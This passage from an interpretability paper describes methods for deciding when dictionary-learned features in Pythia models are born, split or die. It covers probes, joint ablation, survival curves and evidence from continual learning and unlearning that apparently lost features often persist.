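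New features that each fire on a subset of an older feature's inputs are not enough to show that the network changed, because a dictionary can also divide a broad feature. A linear probe, tested on nouns it wasn't trained on, can help distinguish the two cases. If it separates plural nouns for people from other plural nouns equally well before and after the apparent split, only the dictionary's division has changed. If it becomes more accurate, the network has made the distinction easier to read.

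The second test is to remove the latents one at a time and then together. In a temporal split, each latent's effect switches on and off while the group's effect stays fairly steady. Joint removal can also reveal differences that single removals miss. In Pythia-160M, removing Stecher and colleagues' 51 long-lived latents together raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 other broad latents raised it by 0.57 nats, and removing 52 narrow ones raised it by almost nothing. The confidence intervals for the two broad groups overlap, so the contrast with the narrow latents is better supported. Such comparisons need groups of similar size, because removing more latents usually raises the loss more.

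Joint removal would help with the agreement latents that Ge and colleagues saw alternate during training. If latents 50159 and 69636, which both mark the end of a phrase, activate on almost the same tokens and removing both has a steady effect during training, they may be one feature that became more precise. A steady effect alone does not show this, because the network could have replaced one mechanism with another that does the same job.

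The third test is to refit the dictionary at several widths. A change in the network should appear near the same checkpoint each time, while handovers created by the dictionary should become more numerous or shift to other checkpoints. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 59% of the latents in the 512-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, as did 73% of those in the 4,096-latent one. Latents with such matches are the safest ones to assign individual dates.

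A single latent in a narrow dictionary is weaker evidence of a single feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents merges related features. When one latent had to represent both a broad feature and a narrower feature that implies it, the latent pointed mainly towards the broad feature and partly towards the narrow one. A real split can therefore be missed if the dictionary is very narrow, while a very wide dictionary can show a split that did not happen in the network.

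If the tests suggest that several latents stand for one concept, a researcher can date the group by its joint contribution at each checkpoint:

$$G^t = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{i \in \text{group}} z_i\, d_i^t\Big\|^2}$$

This avoids adding decoder norms, whose scales are arbitrary. The group's firing rate is the share of tokens on which at least one member is active, and its indirect effect is measured by removing all the members together. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for treating related latents this way. In Pythia-160M, pushing activations along a category's shared direction raised the score for the category's name by the same median amount as pushing them along the directions of its members.

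The grouping rule needs as much care as the cut-off. Linking latents in a chain can join unrelated concepts, because two vectors can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be perpendicular to each other. Comparing every candidate with one reference latent limits this, but a rule based on direction will still miss a feature whose direction changed at step 1,000. Researchers should also fix the rule before they see when latents appear and disappear, because a loose enough rule can match almost any latent that disappears with one that appears later.

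## When has a feature died?

A feature's death is harder to date than its birth, which requires only one checkpoint at which the feature passes a test. A dead feature must be absent from every later checkpoint, and a failed test is weak evidence of that because the feature may return or may survive in a form the test can't detect. If a feature first fails the test at the last checkpoint, nobody can tell whether it would have recovered with more training.

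Measurement error also matters more for deaths. If a latent's measured indirect effect is 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.10, it falls below a cut-off of 0.1, but the true effect could be as high as 0.15. It is safer to say a feature has died if the whole range of plausible effects lies below the cut-off.

### Three rules for one latent

The decoder norms below are invented. The latent dips early, recovers, and then fades with one brief return.

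| Step | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 34,000 | 61,000 | 102,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, three reasonable rules give three different answers.

| Death rule | Result |
|---|---|
| First fall below the cut-off | Dies after step 64 |
| Last time above the cut-off | Dies after step 61,000 |
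| Below the cut-off at three checkpoints in a row | Never dies |

The first-fall rule treats every dip as a death. The last-time-above rule ignores dips, but the date it gives can change when training continues. A researcher whose checkpoints ended at step 34,000 would have wrongly reported a death after step 9,000, because the feature recovered at step 61,000. Requiring three failures in a row makes both mistakes less likely, but it misses late deaths. On the 32-checkpoint grid that both Pythia crosscoder studies use, the latest death this rule can record is after step 102,000.

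Another option is to set a lower cut-off for death than for birth, so that small fluctuations around a single cut-off don't count as repeated deaths and returns. With a death cut-off of 0.2, this latent dies only at the last checkpoint, so no later measurement can confirm it.

Ge and colleagues count the checkpoints at which a latent is above the cut-off, which gives this latent a lifetime of five. A latent that passes at the first five checkpoints and never again also has a lifetime of five, so the count doesn't show whether a latent stayed above the cut-off without a break. It can, however, limit how many checkpoints the latent could have missed. On the 32-checkpoint grid, a latent that forms at step 1,000 can have a lifetime of at most 21, so one with a lifetime of 20 has missed only one checkpoint.

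### Deaths between separate dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues record a death when a latent is active at one checkpoint and has no accepted match at the next. A chain of matches can't resume after a gap, so a single missed match counts as a death, and a feature that returns counts as a new one. If a feature stays in the network from step 1,000 to the end, and the matching has a 90% chance of finding it at each of the five transitions between their checkpoints, the chance that its record is unbroken is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

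To deal with latents that are still alive at the last checkpoint, they use Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from medical statistics. The estimated share that survives is

$$\hat S = \prod_k \left(1 - \frac{d_k}{n_k}\right)$$

where $n_k$ is the number of latents still under observation at the start of the $k$-th interval after birth, and $d_k$ is the number that die in it. For example, suppose 40 latents are born early enough to be followed for two intervals, and 10 die in each. Another 60 are followed for only one interval, and 15 die. The estimated survival over two intervals is $(1 - 25/100)(1 - 10/30)$, or 50%. Simply counting the latents alive at the end would give 65%, because many of them have had little time to die.

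In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents whose firing is most widely spread at step 1,000 survive to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those whose firing is most concentrated. In Pythia-410M, the figures are 38% and 0.4%. Some of this gap may come from missed matches, because latents with concentrated firing are probably harder to match. A latent that fires on 0.5% of the 20,000 sampled tokens has only 100 firings from which to calculate a correlation. Kaplan–Meier curves account for latents that are still alive when the record ends, but they don't correct for latents wrongly counted as dead.

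### A layer that seems to lose its features

The largest drop in active latents in their data is in the last layer of Pythia-160M, from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. This would count as at least 573 deaths under their rule, yet the model's loss keeps improving over the same period.

The network's activations did change. Their average length rose from 62 to 99, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. Their effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which they vary, fell from 84 to 28, and reached 13 by the end of training. The dictionary represented the changed activations poorly. Up to 32 latents can be active on each token, and the same 37 or so latents filled nearly all of those places across tokens. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction harmed predictions more than replacing them with their average.

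Fitting the dictionary on ten times as much data gave 38 active latents instead of 37, so the dictionary wasn't simply undertrained. But the model computes every prediction from this layer's activations, and its predictions improved, so the activations must still have contained the information those predictions needed. Some features that no longer helped to predict the next token may have disappeared from the layer, but the count of active latents can't show which ones.

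The collapse also distorts the total for the whole network. Stecher and colleagues count a latent's death once for each token on which it used to fire. Counted this way, they find 366,000 deaths after step 10,000 in Pythia-160M and 136,000 in Pythia-410M, and they attribute Pythia-160M's higher figure to the collapse of its last layer.

### The dip and decline of initialization latents

In all three Pythia-160M training runs that Ge and colleagues examined, the norms of initialization latents drop around step 128, recover and then gradually decay. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 64 and 256, so the depth and length of the drop are uncertain.

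The death date in the slow decline depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose a norm falls steadily on a logarithmic time scale, from 0.8 at step 1,000 to 0.2 at step 143,000. It passes 0.5 at about step 12,000 and 0.3 at about step 63,000. A cut-off of zero wouldn't solve this problem, because inactive latents keep small positive norms in these crosscoders.

It is also unclear how much the network loses. These norms are relative to the rest of the activations, so they can fall just because emergent latents have grown. He and colleagues suggest that early-decaying latents in the readout may reflect an early stage in which the model predicts mainly from how often tokens occur, and that later latents take over as it learns to use context. That would be a real change in what the readout does, but the early decay almost vanishes in a dictionary that starts at step 256.

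### Latent 3852

A latent in the Pythia-1B crosscoder of Bayazit and colleagues seems to die and come back. Latent 3852 responds to "man", usually as a singular noun but sometimes as part of a word such as "manned". Its relative indirect effect on verb agreement falls from 0.52 at 1 billion tokens to 0.01 at 4 billion, then rises to 0.46 at 286 billion. The model nevertheless does better on agreement at 4 billion tokens than at 1 billion, so it can do the task without this latent.

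A separate crosscoder, fitted to only the first two of these checkpoints, supports the decline. Its latent 5778, for words beginning with "man", has about a ninth of the effect at 4 billion tokens that it has at 1 billion. The crosscoder for the last two checkpoints doesn't provide similar support for the return. Among its latents with the largest effects, none of the labelled ones responds to "man", but several are unlabelled.

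Few latents matter at the first and last checkpoints but not at the middle one. Bayazit and colleagues found these latents generally harder to interpret than others, and many respond to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks. The latent for "man" is an exception, and so is one for "woman", whose score dips less (0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the three checkpoints).

The published results don't show what happened to latent 3852 at 4 billion tokens. They give no decoder norm or probe accuracy for it at that checkpoint, and its firing rate is uninformative because, without a gate, it is the same at every checkpoint. The rule that sets average effects below 0.1 to zero may also exaggerate the dip. The network is unlikely to have lost the feature completely, since even an untrained network can distinguish "man" from other tokens. More likely, later layers relied on the latent less for a time, another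 latent carried the same information, or the L1 penalty shrank latent 3852's decoder vector. A large decoder norm at that checkpoint in the public crosscoder would rule out shrinkage.

### What can look like a death

The table shows the pattern to expect under each of five explanations for a feature's apparent death. The patterns are for a crosscoder with a gate, except where an old dictionary is mentioned, which is one fitted when the feature was strong. The fresh probe is a classifier trained on labelled text at the later checkpoint and tested on words that were not in its training data.

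| What happened | Decoder norm | Firing rate | Reconstruction contribution | Indirect effect | Fresh probe | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The information is gone | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | No better than a control | Compare with a network that never learned the feature |
| The information is there but unused | Steady | Steady | Steady | Near zero | Accurate | Remove all latents that carry it together, and test other outputs |
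| Another latent has taken over | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Accurate | Measure both latents' joint contribution and effect |
| The direction has turned | Steady in a crosscoder | Low in the old dictionary | Low along the old direction | Low along the old direction | Accurate | Map new activations onto old ones and reapply the old dictionary |
| The penalty has removed a weak decoder vector | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero | Better than a control | Compute the error ratio from latent scaling |

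The four tests give the same results whether a feature is really lost, taken over by another latent, or shrunk by a penalty that is too strong. Agreement among them therefore does not establish that the feature has died. Only the probe distinguishes real loss from the other two cases. The ratios of Minder and colleagues can distinguish takeover from shrinkage by showing whether the missing information is in the reconstruction or in the error.

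A failed probe doesn't prove that a feature has died, because the information may still be present in another layer or in a form that no linear classifier can read.

A feature can also become harder to read without its vector getting shorter. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes this as a loss of allocated capacity, meaning that the feature overlaps more with others. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1, and 20 other features of the same strength are active on each token. If each has a cosine of 0.05 with the feature's direction, half of them positive and half negative on average, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.22. A cut-off at 0.5 then misclassifies about 1% of tokens. If the cosines grow to 0.2, the standard deviation rises to 0.89 and the error rate to about 29%, although the feature's vector hasn't changed. A fresh probe could avoid some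 of this noise by using a different direction.

### Do lost features remain in the network?

The evidence that they often do comes mostly from networks trained on one task and then another. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on successive sets of classes and tracked what remained of the earlier ones. They fitted a sparse autoencoder after a task, then applied it to later versions of the network on the same images. They counted a latent as active if its code exceeded its original average on at least 5% of the images.

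Many latents became inactive. The researchers fitted a linear map from the later activations back to the earlier ones and applied the old dictionary to the mapped activations. This reactivated a large share of the latents, which suggests that much of the apparent loss came from changes in direction. For latents that stayed inactive, they trained classifiers on the later activations to predict where each latent had originally fired. They called a latent lost only if its classifier had an F1 score of exactly zero, and no latent met this criterion.

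That is a very demanding definition of loss, because a single correct positive prediction puts F1 above zero. For a latent active on 10% of images, random guesses at the same rate would score about 0.1. The average scores are more informative. With ordinary training, they fell as the network learned more tasks, so some information became harder to recover. They hardly changed with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the network to preserve its earlier outputs. Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low score may mean that little of the latent is recoverable.

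A model can stop giving correct answers well before it loses the knowledge behind them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a language model's accuracy on its first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a second. On a recovery test, where a model without the knowledge should score close to zero, the model still scored nearly 100% at that point and 96% at the end of the second task. A death rule based on the model's answers would have dated the loss to the first 150 steps.

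Unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a network, gives a similar result. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that a classifier's accuracy on the class to be forgotten drops to nearly zero within a few iterations, while a linear probe's accuracy barely changes. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) adds a control, a network retrained without that class. The class was not linearly separable in the retrained network, but a probe could still recover it after several unlearning methods had reduced output accuracy to about zero. This control is necessary for claiming that a feature survived, because features learned for other classes can help a probe recognise a class the network never saw. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* notes that even its reference model contains such transferable features.

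Relearning provides a further test that doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If traces of a feature remain, the network should relearn it faster than a comparable network that never had it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests this on speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. The researchers retrain the models on the first language, check performance every 100 steps, and estimate how many steps they need to reach a fixed accuracy. If a model needs 600 steps and a control that knew only the second language needs 1,000, the saving is 40%. To find which layers carry the advantage, the researchers also swap groups of layers between the two kinds of model. They let the layers at the joins adapt for 2,000 steps before retraining, so that a rotation of the activations doesn't hide what the swapped layers retain.

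For a feature that seems to die during pretraining, a researcher could retrain the later checkpoint on text rich in that feature. The control is harder to get because it has to match the checkpoint in everything except having learned the feature. An earlier checkpoint is unsuitable because its training on everything else is also less complete. The best control would be a second model trained to the same step on the same text with the relevant passages removed, which is feasible for a model the size of Pythia-160M. Most of the experiments above changed the training data, while pretraining usually uses the same mixture throughout. Features that fade during pretraining may therefore leave weaker or stronger traces than these results suggest.
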